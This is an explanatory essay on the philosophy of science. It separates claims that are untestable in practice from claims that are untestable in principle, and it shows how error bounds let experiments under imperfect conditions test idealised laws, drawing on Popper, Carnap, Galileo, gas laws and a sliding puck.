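# Untestable in practice, testable in principle: generalisations about ideal conditions

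## What is the difference between untestable in practice and untestable in principle?

An idealised generalisation is a claim about what happens under ideal conditions, which real cases never fully meet. For example, a puck on perfectly frictionless ice keeps its speed. Nobody has slid a puck across perfectly frictionless ice, and very likely nobody ever will, but physicists still hold the claim true and use it whenever they work out how a real puck moves on real ice. Chemists reason in a similar way about perfectly pure substances, economists about markets in which bargaining costs nothing, and decision theorists about people who never choose inconsistently.

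Nobody can directly check the claim that a puck on perfectly frictionless ice would not slow down, but anyone can describe an observation that would contradict it, such as a puck slowing down and stopping on a frictionless rink. This distinguishes it from the claim that an undetectable spirit rides on every puck, which no observation could contradict because such a spirit is compatible with whatever pucks do.

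A *potential falsifier* of a claim is a describable observation that, if made, would contradict the claim. A claim is *falsifiable in principle* if it has at least one potential falsifier, whether or not anyone could ever make the observation. A claim is *testable in practice* if people have the means to test it. The puck claim is falsifiable in principle but cannot be tested directly in practice.

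### Popper's two senses of "falsifiable"

Karl Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, traced his technical use of "falsifiable" to publications of 1933 and 1934. He wanted a criterion of demarcation to distinguish the statements of the empirical sciences from those of metaphysics, pseudo-science, mathematics and logic. He proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science if and only if it is falsifiable, and that it is falsifiable if and only if at least one possible "basic statement" contradicts it. A basic statement reports a particular event at a particular place and time. The event need not have happened, but it must be logically possible for it to happen and for someone to observe it.

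Popper gives the example of a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. He remarks that the report is false, but it still contradicts "all swans are white", and that conflict is enough to make the generalisation falsifiable. A matching report for the puck would be that at noon last Tuesday, on a perfectly frictionless rink in Oslo, a puck slowed from ten metres per second to five. This report is also false, because Oslo has no such rink, but it contradicts the puck claim in the same way.

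In an introduction dated 1982, Popper complained that critics had confused two meanings of "falsifiable". A theory is falsifiable in the logical sense if some possible basic statement conflicts with it, and in the other sense if somebody could prove conclusively that it is false. Popper held that no empirical theory can be conclusively proved false, because a determined defender can always find a way to save it, and he said he had pointed this out from the beginning.

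Popper's example was J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge fills the whole atom. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, students of Ernest Rutherford, shot alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that roughly one in twenty thousand bounced back. This result was wildly unexpected under Thomson's model, but not logically impossible. Rutherford and others gave the model up anyway, and Popper counted their decision as a falsification, as definite as human fallibility allows.

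A little logic explains why the conclusive proof is never available. Nickles (2004), in the encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability*, sets it out using an argument of the physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, so the full inference has the form

(H & A₁ & … & Aₙ) → O.

If O turns out false, at least one item inside the brackets is false, but logic alone does not determine which. For the puck, the auxiliary assumptions include that the rink is level, that no air drags on the puck and that the speed gauge works. Someone who saw the puck slow down on supposedly frictionless ice could blame any of them.

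Neither of Popper's two meanings covers whether people now have the means to run a test. "All swans are white" is testable in practice because people can go and look at swans, though no sighting would refute it beyond all possible dispute. By contrast, Nickles's example "all life in the universe uses the genetic coding found on Earth" is falsifiable in principle, but nobody could test it when he wrote because nobody had found life elsewhere. His example of a claim that is untestable even in principle is that a divine being recreates the universe at each instant, since no test follows from it. The puck claim resembles the one about the genetic code. It cannot be conclusively refuted, but that is true of every empirical claim and is not a particular objection to idealised ones.

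A claim can be falsifiable in the logical sense and still be nonsense. "A puck on perfectly frictionless ice doubles its speed every minute" is an example, since it has potential falsifiers. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, makes this point against Popper's proposal to separate science from pseudoscience by falsifiability. He observes that the flat-earth theories of the nineteenth century were falsifiable, because they implied enormous sailing distances in the far southern oceans, but were still crank science. He would use evidential support instead to separate good science from bad. Whether or not he is right about that, a claim like the one about the puck has content because it has potential falsifiers, but they give us no reason to believe it.

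Norton also calls the atomic theory unfalsifiable for most of its history, because atoms were supposed to be far too small for anyone to discern. He is using the word differently from Popper, whose definition does not depend on how small a thing people's eyes and instruments can discern.

### The far side of the Moon

A similar distinction had already come up in arguments about verification. The logical positivists, a movement centred on the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, held that a statement is meaningful only if experience could verify it or if it is true by logic and the meanings of its words. A critic could ask whether this made statements that nobody could yet check meaningless. For example, nobody in 1930 had seen the far side of the Moon, which always faces away from the Earth, so nobody could check a claim that there were mountains there.

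Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, argued in 1932 that a sentence about mountains on the far side of the Moon was meaningful even though nobody could check it. He required only that verification be logically possible, so the sentence would keep its meaning even if science showed that no human being could ever reach the far side. A. J. Ayer used the same example in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew which observations would settle the question if he were able to make them. He therefore called the statement verifiable in principle, though not in practice. In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed the far side, which changed what people could check without changing the sentence's meaning.

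Other claims that were once untestable in practice have become testable. Nickles recalls that Auguste Comte said in the nineteenth century that nobody could ever know which chemical elements the Sun contains. Within a few years astronomers were identifying them from the spectrum of sunlight, and they found one, helium, that chemists had not yet found on Earth. When Wolfgang Pauli postulated the neutrino in 1931, no known method could detect a particle that hardly interacts with ordinary matter. Physicists now detect several kinds of neutrino.

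Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, made the distinction more precise in his paper "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37). He called a sentence *testable* if people know a procedure, such as an experiment, that would yield evidence for or against it. He called it *confirmable* if they know what would count for or against it, even if they don't know how to bring that about. The sentence about the Moon was confirmable before 1959 and became testable once there were rockets. The puck claim is confirmable but not directly testable, because nobody knows how to produce perfectly frictionless ice.

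The comparison with the Moon has limits, however. In 1936 it was fairly clear that distance was the obstacle for Ayer and what kind of machine would overcome it, but no one has a design for a machine that eliminates friction entirely.

### What "if" means when nothing meets the condition

So far we have treated the puck claim as an ordinary generalisation, like the one about swans. Unlike swans, however, pucks on perfectly frictionless ice do not exist, so it is unclear at first what a generalisation about them could be true or false of.

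In elementary logic the claim would read "for every x, if x is ideal (a puck on perfectly frictionless ice), then x is G (keeps its speed)". Logicians count a plain "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so a single ideal puck that slowed down would make the generalisation false. There are no ideal pucks, so the generalisation is *vacuously true*, meaning true only because nothing meets the condition in the "if" part.

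If "all ideal pucks keep their speed" is true merely because there are no ideal pucks, then "all ideal pucks double their speed each minute" is true for the same reason. The two generalisations do not contradict each other, since together they imply only that there are no ideal pucks, which everybody knew. A physicist who stopped at this reading would have no reason to prefer Newton's account of the puck to any other.

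Carnap met the same problem when he tried to define "soluble in water". The plain conditional "if anyone puts it in water, it dissolves" fails as a definition because a plain conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. A wooden match that somebody burnt up yesterday, and that never touched water, would count as soluble even though wood is not.

When chemists call something soluble, they mean that it *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. The puck claim needs to be read the same way, as saying that if something were a puck on perfectly frictionless ice, it would keep its speed. On this reading, the claim conflicts with the rival claim that the puck would double its speed, because a moving puck could not do both.

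The readings differ even when the "if" part has many instances. Popper's example was the moa, a large extinct bird of New Zealand. Suppose that moas could easily live for sixty years or more in good conditions, that a virus was present in New Zealand, that no moa there ever reached fifty, and that no moa ever lived or will live anywhere else. Then "all moas die before the age of fifty" is true without exception, but it is not a law of nature, because a moa free of the virus would have lived longer. The plain generalisation is true of every actual moa but is a bad guide to what would have happened in other circumstances.

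Popper turned this into a definition. Consider every possible world that has the same laws of nature as the actual one and differs from it, if at all, only in its initial conditions, that is, in how things happen to be arranged at the start. Let N be the class of statements that are true in all of these worlds. Then

"if A then necessarily B" is true if and only if the plain conditional "if A then B" belongs to N.

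The generalisation about moas is true in the actual world but false in some world without the virus, so it is not in N. The puck claim is in N only if a puck keeps its speed on perfectly frictionless ice in every world of the collection that contains such ice. Whether the claim is true then depends on more than the absence of such ice from the actual world.

Many philosophers now prefer David Lewis's account in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the worlds with A that most resemble the actual one. These worlds may depart a little from the actual laws if A cannot be true otherwise, which matters for impossible conditions.

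Scientists need the "would" reading because they reason from idealised claims to real cases. To predict the path of a real puck, a physicist starts from what the puck would do without friction and then works out how much speed friction takes away. A vacuous truth is useless as a starting point, since it is equally consistent with a puck that would have kept its speed and one that would have doubled it. An engineer who polishes a surface to make things slide further also relies on a belief about what less friction would do.

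The claim keeps its potential falsifier when "is" becomes "would", even though nobody observes what would have happened. This is because the "would" claim implies the plain generalisation on both Popper's account and Lewis's. Popper's collection of worlds includes the actual world, so anything true in all of them is true here. In Lewis's account, no world resembles the actual world more than it resembles itself, so if A is in fact true, B must also be true for the conditional to hold. Whatever contradicts the plain generalisation therefore contradicts the "would" claim too. An actual puck that slowed down on actual perfectly frictionless ice would contradict both.

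The "would" claim is stronger than the plain generalisation. In a world without frictionless ice, the plain generalisation cannot be false, but the "would" claim can be, and no direct observation will ever show that it is. For example, the claim that the ideal puck would double its speed has potential falsifiers and is false, but the evidence against it has to come indirectly, from pucks on smoother and smoother real ice.

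### Three obstacles to a direct test

People who call ideal conditions "impossible" may mean different obstacles, some of which are more serious problems for a claim than others.

Sometimes an ideal condition does not occur but could. No rink is free of friction, and no market is free of the cost of finding a buyer and drawing up a contract. Physicists long treated liquids without viscosity (internal friction) as a textbook fiction. In 1938, experimenters reported that liquid helium, cooled to about two degrees above absolute zero, flows through very narrow channels with no measurable viscosity. This discovery did not require any change to the concept of frictionless flow.

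In other cases the laws of nature forbid the conditions. According to the third law of thermodynamics, no finite series of steps can cool anything to absolute zero, though laboratories have cooled clouds of atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above it. Physicists still make claims about that temperature, for instance that a perfect crystal at absolute zero has zero entropy (roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what can be observed from outside). The puck may belong here as well. Ice molecules attract the molecules of whatever rests on them, so arguably nothing could be ice and exert no friction at all.

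There is a good argument that a claim about a physically impossible condition is still falsifiable in principle. Popper required a potential falsifier to be logically possible, and "a perfect crystal at absolute zero had a good deal of entropy left" involves no contradiction. Schlick took the same view of verification. Requiring falsifiers to be *physically* possible would be absurd, because then no true law would be falsifiable and only false laws could count as empirical. For example, a working perpetual motion machine would falsify the law of conservation of energy, but if the law is true, such a machine is physically impossible.

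The case for the opposite answer is stronger than it may seem. Conservation of energy itself rules out the event that would refute it, so if the law is false, that event may happen. The claim about the crystal's entropy is different, because another law, the third law, prevents the test whether the claim is true or false. Accepting a report of a crystal at absolute zero would mean rejecting the third law, and physicists would probably suspect a faulty thermometer first.

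Popper's definition of necessity has another problem. All the worlds in his collection share the actual laws, so none contains a crystal at absolute zero. The conditional "if a crystal is at absolute zero, then it has zero entropy" is therefore vacuously true in all of them, but so is "if a crystal is at absolute zero, then it has a great deal of entropy". Popper knew of this consequence and used it against philosophers who wanted to translate "there is a flower-pot at this place" into "anyone who looked there would see one". If the laws of nature prevent anybody from looking at a place, the translation is true of that place, which would imply that there is a flower-pot in the centre of the Sun.

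Both answers are defensible because, as Popper insisted, falsifiability is relative to a class of potential falsifiers that somebody has to specify. The claim about the crystal is falsifiable if that class includes every logically possible observation, but not if it excludes observations that conflict with accepted physics. The wider class seems the better choice, for the reason that perpetual motion illustrates, and Lewis's wider range of possible worlds keeps the "would" claim from being vacuous. But falsifiability in this sense is of little use in the laboratory, since everyone agrees that the falsifier will never turn up. Physicists' confidence in the claim rests instead on measurements of very cold crystals and on a theory that connects those measurements with the limit.

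Even if the ideal conditions did occur, nobody could recognise them. Suppose a rink had a friction coefficient (the ratio of the friction to the weight pressing down) of exactly zero. A gauge accurate to one part in ten thousand would read zero, but it would also read zero if the coefficient were one in a million. A better gauge could detect smaller coefficients, but no measurement of finite precision can establish that a quantity is exactly zero.

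To directly refute the claim that a puck on frictionless ice keeps its speed, an observer must establish both that the ice had no friction and that the puck slowed down. A measurement with finite precision can establish that the puck slowed down, since a drop from ten metres per second to five is far larger than any reasonable error. But it can't establish that friction was exactly zero, so any report that would directly refute the claim must go beyond what anyone has measured.

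Popper required a potential falsifier to be an event that it is logically possible to observe. Exact zeros are not observable, so the puck claim might seem never to have had a potential falsifier. This seems to threaten falsifiability more seriously than the third law does. Popper's view of observation reports offers a reply. He argued that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anybody sees, because calling something water implies a great deal about how it would behave in other tests. Scientists accept such reports provisionally, after as much checking as seems worthwhile, and they could accept "this ice is frictionless" in the same way. The reply is fair, but anyone who accepts that report has in fact accepted that the friction was too small to matter, so the evidence tests a claim about very slippery ice.

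### Claims that no observation could contradict

Despite all these obstacles, it is clear what observation would count against each claim. For other claims, nobody can describe such an observation, and some of these are easy to mistake for claims like the one about the puck.

The simplest claims that are untestable in principle are existence claims without limits of place or time. Popper's example is the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If someone performs a ceremony and the devil doesn't appear, he may have left out an essential detail. No number of failures contradicts the claim, though a single success would go a long way towards verifying it. Norton's example is the claim that there is an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen. Observation alone could exclude this only through a search of all places and all times. Chemists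 exclude it because atomic physics leaves no room for an element between those two. The claim conflicts with a well-supported theory, but no single observation contradicts it by itself.

"Perfectly frictionless ice exists somewhere" is untestable in principle, because no search could count against it. The generalisation "a puck on perfectly frictionless ice keeps its speed" is testable in principle, and it does not imply that such ice exists. People who reject an idealised generalisation because its conditions never occur are often, in effect, rejecting the existence claim. An existence claim becomes testable when it is limited to a particular place. For example, a search could count against "there is perfectly frictionless ice in this building", as far as the precision of the instruments allows.

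Observation can neither verify nor falsify an "all-and-some" statement, a term that comes from the philosopher John Watkins. A standard example is that every metal has some solvent. If a chemist tries a thousand liquids on a lump of metal and none dissolves it, the statement isn't falsified, because another liquid might. If she finds a solvent for every metal in her laboratory, the statement still isn't verified, because there may be other metals.

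Watkins (1957), in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, argued that a class of influential doctrines occupies a no-man's-land between the two kinds of statement his title names. An analytic statement, for Watkins, has to be compatible with every synthetic one, a synthetic statement being one that logic and meaning alone do not settle. "Every metal has some solvent" fails this condition, since it conflicts with "there is a metal that nothing dissolves", so it is no mere truth of logic. And still no observation can contradict it. Hempel (2009), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, replied that Watkins's arguments give no sound basis for a class of statements that are synthetic and yet not empirical. Mongin (2008), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, took the question up again with the theory of utility as his example. (Both years are those of online publication;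 Hempel's reply first appeared in 1958 and Mongin's paper in 1986.)

Some of the disagreement is about what "empirical" means. A chemist who has dissolved fifty metals has some reason to expect that the next will dissolve too, and a philosopher who counts this as evidence may well call the statement empirical, but such evidence does not make it falsifiable. Nor does the form "for every x there is some y" by itself make a statement unfalsifiable. Popper pointed out that the trouble lies in a "there is" without bounds. No finite run of tosses can falsify "After every toss that lands heads, there is a toss that lands tails", because the tails may still come later. "After every toss that lands heads, the very next toss lands tails" specifies which toss must land tails, so two heads in a row would falsify it.

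Utility theory claims that for every person there is some numerical scale of value such that the person always prefers the option that scores higher. This claim has an all-and-some form, but its "some" is not as unbounded as it looks, because an observer can refute the claim without trying every scale. If someone steadily prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, no scale fits, because the apple would have to score higher than itself. The claim therefore has potential falsifiers, but it loses them if the theorist allows that the person's tastes may have changed between choices.

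Claims about ideal conditions can be unfalsifiable without anyone noticing. Take the statement that a puck's loss of speed can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes by making the ice slippery enough. This means that for every tolerance, there is some degree of slipperiness beyond which the loss stays within the tolerance. A puck that slows too much on very slippery ice does not contradict the statement, since the loss might be within the tolerance on even more slippery ice. The statement becomes falsifiable only when it includes an error bound that specifies how slippery is enough. The thesis that all human actions are selfish has a similar form, since it says that for every action there is some selfish motive. Popper lists it among his unfalsifiable examples because no generous act can show that there was no hidden selfish motive.

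A claim can also become unfalsifiable because of how someone defends it. Popper imagines a person who, when shown a black swan, answers that it cannot be a swan, because being white is essential to swans. For this person, "all swans are white" has become unfalsifiable, although its wording is unchanged, because he has ruled out the possibility of anyone observing a non-white swan. Popper's remedy is to ask a theory's advocates to describe in advance at least some observations that would make them regard it as false.

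The puck claim is unusually open to this abuse because friction opposes sliding, and its most obvious sign is that sliding things slow down. If someone counts ice as perfectly frictionless only when pucks keep their speed on it, no result can refute the claim, since a puck that slows shows only that the ice was not ideal. To keep the claim empirical, an experimenter needs a way to detect friction that does not depend on whether the puck slows. Rubbing produces heat, so the experimenter can look for warming where the puck touches the ice. Another method is to measure the force needed to drag the puck slowly along with a spring balance. If the balance showed no pull, the ice did not warm, and the puck still slowed with no air or slope to account for it, that would be evidence against the claim.

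### Theorems

The same words about the puck can also express a piece of mathematics. Newton's second law equates the force on a body with its mass times its acceleration. In the usual simple model, friction on level ice equals μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a moving puck with speed v and no other horizontal force this gives

m · dv/dt = −μmg, and hence dv/dt = −μg.

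If μ is zero, dv/dt is zero, so v is constant. It is a theorem that v is constant *given these equations*, so it is checked by algebra, and no observation tests it. If physicists watched a puck lose speed on ice that every independent check had found frictionless, they would keep the algebra and conclude that Newton's law or the friction formula fails to describe pucks, or that they had overlooked a force.

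An older example is the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees if Euclid's axioms hold. If a surveyor measured a huge triangle of light rays and found a different sum, well outside her instruments' margin of error, she would learn something about space or light, but she would not have found a mistake in Euclid's proof. Popper accordingly classed mathematics and logic as outside empirical science, though he did not mean this as a criticism.

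Observation cannot refute a theorem or a self-protecting claim, but the two are otherwise unalike. Someone who proves the theorem claims only that a conclusion follows from certain premises. The proof does not show whether a puck, or anything else, satisfies those premises.

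## How do imperfect conditions test a claim about perfect ones?

A proof cannot show how pucks behave, so the evidence has to come from real ice, which always has some friction. Galileo had the same problem when he wanted to know how bodies would fall in a vacuum, because he had no vacuum to test them in.

### Galileo's thinner and thinner media

Galileo (1638) gave his answer in *Two New Sciences* as a conversation between Salviati, who speaks for Galileo's new science, and Simplicio, who defends Aristotle. Aristotle held that a body falls faster in proportion to its weight and to the thinness of the medium. A vacuum is infinitely thin, so a body would cross it instantly, and Aristotle used this absurdity to argue against the vacuum. Salviati concludes instead that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a medium without resistance.

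Salviati admits that no vacuum is available, so he proposes to compare dense media with thin ones. If the differences in speed between materials shrink as the medium gets thinner, and almost vanish in a very thin one, he thinks it "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum. In mercury, gold sinks while lead floats. In water, an egg made of marble sinks a hundred times as fast as a hen's egg, but in air it is less than four finger-breadths ahead after a fall of twenty cubits (a cubit is roughly half a metre).

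Simplicio objects that a lead ball would leave an inflated bladder far behind if the fall were long enough. Salviati agrees, and says this supports his own view. If weight itself set the speeds, the ratio between the distances the two bodies cover would stay the same throughout the fall. Instead, the heavy body's lead grows as a fraction of the distance fallen, by his figures from less than a tenth after one cubit to a third after twelve and nine tenths after a hundred. Air resistance explains this growth, because it increases with speed.

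Measurements in air could also rule out a rival claim. By Aristotle's rule, a hundred-pound iron ball dropped from a hundred cubits lands before a one-pound ball has fallen a single cubit. Salviati reports a gap of two finger-breadths. He concedes this error in his own claim but points out that Aristotle's error is about ninety-nine cubits.

Galileo then calculated how much difference the air should make. He assumed that a medium reduces a body's speed by the same fraction by which buoyancy reduces its weight. He supposed lead to be ten thousand times as heavy as air and ebony a thousand times, so lead would lose one ten-thousandth of its speed and ebony one thousandth. If both were dropped from a tower of two hundred cubits, the ebony ball should therefore be less than four inches behind when the lead one landed. He was wrong because drag slows a fast-falling ball far more than buoyancy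 does. On a modern estimate for balls ten centimetres across, the ebony would be several metres behind. A careful test from such a tower would have contradicted Galileo's prediction even though he was right about the vacuum.

Later in the seventeenth century, instrument makers built pumps that could remove most of the air from a glass tube. Museo Galileo's *Feather and guinea experiment* describes a demonstration these pumps made possible, in which a feather and a gold coin fall together. Even the best pump leaves some air behind, so the objects still fell through a medium, though a far thinner one than Galileo had.

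Galileo also claimed that a falling body gains equal amounts of speed in equal times. Free fall is too quick to time, according to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, so he slowed the motion down with a slope. *Two New Sciences* describes how he rolled a hard bronze ball down a straight groove, lined with smooth parchment, in a board twelve cubits long. He measured time by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel during each descent, and repeated runs agreed to within a tenth of a pulse-beat. The ball covered a quarter of the groove in half the time it took to cover the whole. In a hundred trials, at every slope he tried, the distances were proportional to the squares of the times, as they should be if speed grows steadily.

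To apply this to vertical fall, Galileo had to assume that the pattern would hold as the board got steeper. He was wise to rely on the ratio of distances, because rolling does not change it. A solid ball that rolls without slipping down a flat slope accelerates at only five sevenths the rate of one that slides without friction. Extending the rolling ball's acceleration to the vertical would have given about 7 metres per second squared for free fall instead of 9.8.

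The same book contains an earlier version of the puck claim. In its fourth part, *The Motion of Projectiles*, Galileo states that a particle on a frictionless horizontal plane keeps moving uniformly for ever, provided that the plane has no edge.

### Error bounds

Galileo said what would make his claim about the vacuum probable, but not exactly what would refute it. The following reconstruction, which is in modern notation and not Galileo's own, shows what a refutation requires.

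Let d be the distance of the real conditions from the ideal ones, with d = 0 at the ideal, and let f(d) be the value of some quantity at that distance. The idealised generalisation is f(0) = c. Suppose that it comes with an error bound, a limit on how far real behaviour may differ from ideal behaviour:

|f(d) − c| ≤ K·d,

where K is a fixed number. An experimenter takes a reading y at distance d with an instrument that is accurate to within e. The reading cannot differ from c by more than the instrument's error and the effect of the imperfect conditions added together:

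|y − c| ≤ |y − f(d)| + |f(d) − c| ≤ e + K·d.

If |y − c| is greater than K·d + e, the claim and the bound cannot both be true. As in Duhem's argument about auxiliary assumptions, logic does not determine which to give up. For the lead and ebony balls, the claim was true and the bound was false. If an experimenter knows d only to within a margin δ, the limit becomes K·(d + δ) + e.

A reading that agrees with a claim also rules out some rival claims. Suppose an instrument with a maximum error of e gives a reading of y at distance d from ideal conditions, and the claims all say that the true value changes by at most K per unit of distance. The reading then refutes any claim whose value under ideal conditions, f(0), differs from y by more than K·d + e. Readings taken closer to the ideal narrow the range of remaining values, but the instrument's error limits how narrow it can get.

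Without a bound on how fast the quantity can change, no finite set of readings can refute the claim. If an experimenter has readings at a thousand distances, all greater than zero, any value for f(0) can still be joined to the nearest reading with a straight line. The result is a continuous curve that fits all the data and has the chosen value at the ideal. Requiring the quantity to change smoothly does not help, because a smooth curve can bend as sharply as necessary between the nearest reading and zero.

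But weaker information than a value for K can be enough. If a disturbing factor can only increase the quantity, then f(0) is at most f(d), so each reading gives an upper limit of y + e on f(0). If the experimenter knows how sharply the curve can bend, she can extrapolate. The straight line through the values at d and 2d reaches 2f(d) − f(2d) at zero. If the second derivative of f is never larger than M in size, this differs from f(0) by at most M·d², so halving d cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

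The value of K usually comes from a theory of the disturbing factor. Chua (2025), in *Not Quite Killing It*, discusses an example of Norton's, a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where k is the strength of the resistance. At time t this gives

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

If air resistance slows a falling body at a rate of k times its speed, a body dropped from rest has speed v = g(1 − e^(−kt))/k after time t, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Without resistance the speed would be gt, and the real speed is never more than gkt²/2 below that. Here k is the distance from the ideal, and the error is at most K times k, where K is gt²/2. If k is 0.01 per second, the real speed is at most 1% below gt after two seconds and at most 10% below it after twenty. The bound gets looser as the fall goes on, which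 is what Salviati told Simplicio about the lead and the bladder.

Antoniou and Thébault (2024), in *Theories Without Models*, call an idealisation controlled when current science can explain why its effects are negligible to the degree required. They add that scientists typically do this by estimating how far the idealised prediction deviates from the exact one. By this standard, v = gt is controlled for short falls in thin media. Galileo thought his comparison of lead and ebony was also controlled, but it was not.

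### The puck in numbers

In the simple model of friction, a puck decelerates at μg, so from a starting speed v it slides v²/(2μg) before it stops. At a starting speed of 2 metres per second, it slides about 2, 20 and 200 metres for friction coefficients (μ) of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Here the distance from the ideal is μ and the quantity is the deceleration, which is zero when μ is zero, according to the puck claim. We can take K to be 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than g, to allow for small errors in the friction formula.

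Suppose someone holds a rival view that pucks tend to slow down on their own, losing 0.02 metres per second every second even without friction. The table compares the two views for an airless rink and a gauge that measures deceleration to within 0.01 metres per second squared.

| Friction coefficient | Sliding distance on the puck claim | Highest reading the puck claim allows (m/s²) | Deceleration on the rival view (m/s²) | Sliding distance on the rival view |
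|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 m | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2 m |
| 0.01 | 20 m | 0.11 | 0.118 | 17 m |
| 0.001 | 200 m | 0.02 | 0.030 | 67 m |

We can find out which view is wrong without reaching zero friction. On the roughest ice, friction masks the difference between the two views' predictions. On the smoothest, the rival view predicts that the puck would stop after a third of the distance, with a deceleration well over the limit.

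As before, the experimenter has to measure friction with something like a spring balance, because if she calculated it from the slowing, no reading could exceed the limit. The balance has to be precise, since a 170-gram puck weighs about 1.67 newtons and, at a coefficient of 0.001, the pull is less than two thousandths of a newton. If the balance is accurate to one thousandth of a newton, the coefficient is uncertain by 0.0006 and the limit in the last row rises from 0.02 to 0.026, still below the rival's 0.030. Friction on ice also varies with speed, so she should drag the puck at several speeds.

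It would be easy to forget the air.

In ordinary air, drag slows a puck moving at 2 metres per second by very roughly 0.03 metres per second every second. That is about three times the effect of friction on the smoothest ice, and the puck stops after about 100 metres instead of 200. An experimenter who had allowed only for friction would wrongly conclude that she had refuted the puck claim. The bound therefore has to include a term for every disturbing factor that matters, in this case friction and air density.

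### A gas at low pressure

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other, which is true of no gas. The ratio PV/nRT would be exactly 1 for an ideal gas. For a real gas at low pressure, chemists use the correction

PV/nRT ≈ 1 + BP/RT,

where B, the second virial coefficient, depends on the gas and the temperature.

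Peter Atkins's textbook *Physical Chemistry* gives B for carbon dioxide at 0 °C as about −150 cubic centimetres per mole. The ratio is therefore below 1 by about 0.66% at a pressure of one bar (roughly that of the atmosphere), by 0.066% at a tenth of a bar and by 0.0066% at a hundredth. Weighing the gas confirms the size of the effect. At atmospheric pressure and 0 °C, a litre of carbon dioxide weighs about 1.977 grams, while the ideal gas law predicts 1.964. The correction is no use at high pressure, because the gas starts to liquefy at about 35 bar.

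If K is 0.007 per bar and the apparatus is accurate to 0.0005, a measured ratio at 0.1 bar that differs from 1 by more than 0.0012 would show that the law and the bound are not both true.

Chemists often get B from the same measurements, by plotting the ratio against the pressure. This may look as circular as calculating friction from the slowing of the puck, but it isn't. The slope of the line fixes B, while the point where the line meets zero pressure is left open, and it could have been 0.99. Physicists can also calculate B from the energy u(r) of two molecules at a distance r:

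B = 2πN ∫ (1 − e^(−u(r)/kT)) r² dr,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, N is Avogadro's number and k is now Boltzmann's constant. Information about u(r) can come from quite different experiments, for instance on the viscosity of the gas.

### Laymon, McMullin and Nowak

In a 1985 paper on idealisation and the testing of theories, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a criterion that does not require an explicit bound. To get a prediction out of a theory, scientists usually have to use simplified descriptions that they know to be false, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence against the theory. Laymon suggested making the descriptions more realistic and checking whether the predictions improve. If they do, this confirms the theory, and if they do not, it counts against it.

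Carbon dioxide makes a good test case. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

allows for the attraction between molecules with a and for their size with b. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use it to show when the ideal gas law is safe, namely at low pressure and high temperature, where the two corrections hardly matter. At low pressure the equation implies that B = b − a/RT. With the usual constants for carbon dioxide this comes to about −118 cubic centimetres per mole, and so to a deviation of 0.52% at one bar. The ideal law predicts none, and the measured figure is 0.66%, so the more realistic description does better.

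But the same example shows that the criterion can mislead when applied to a single correction. Suppose a chemist allows for the size of the molecules but not for their attraction. Her description is more realistic than the ideal one, yet she now predicts a ratio about 0.19% *above* 1, which is further from the truth than the ideal prediction. The errors from the ideal gas law's two false assumptions partly cancel, so correcting only one makes the prediction worse. Laymon's criterion is therefore more plausible for a series of corrections than for a single one.

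Ernan McMullin's paper "Galilean Idealization" (1985) asks when corrections to a model support it. Galileo simplified in practice, by polishing the groove, and in thought, by asking what would happen in a void. McMullin argued that in either case a scientist can later put back what she left out, and that if the model is broadly correct, it will suggest how. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron orbits a nucleus that stays still, as if it were infinitely heavy. The model implied that a certain constant for ionised helium is exactly four times the one for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr recalculated the ratio using the nuclei's actual masses, which allowed them to move slightly, and got 4.00163.

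McMullin distrusted corrections without such a rationale. Isaac Newton's treatment of sound is an example. Newton calculated a speed of 979 feet per second, compared with a measured 1,142, and closed the gap with convenient assumptions about the size of air particles and the vapour between them. Pierre-Simon Laplace later found that the real fault was Newton's assumption, in effect, that air stays at a constant temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. The air warms up, and allowing for this gives nearly the right speed. Both corrections fitted the measurement, but only Laplace's was also true independently of it.

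Leszek Nowak, a Polish philosopher who drew on the method of Marx's *Capital*, described the procedure more formally in *The Structure of Idealization* (1980). A theory begins with a law that holds on the condition that several secondary factors are zero. Scientists then drop these conditions one at a time and adjust the law at each step, which Nowak called concretisation. For the puck, the steps might be:

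- if friction and air resistance are both zero, the deceleration is 0;
- if only air resistance is zero, the deceleration is μg;
- if neither is zero, the deceleration is μg + βv², where β depends on the air and the puck's shape.

For a puck moving at 2 metres per second on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.001, these steps predict first that it slides for ever, then that it slides 200 metres, and then about 100. In practice, scientists stop adding factors when the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. Nowak's scheme gives the order in which to add them, but to know when to stop, scientists still need to estimate the effect of the factors they have left out, which is again an error bound.

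### Does using an idealisation require de-idealisation?

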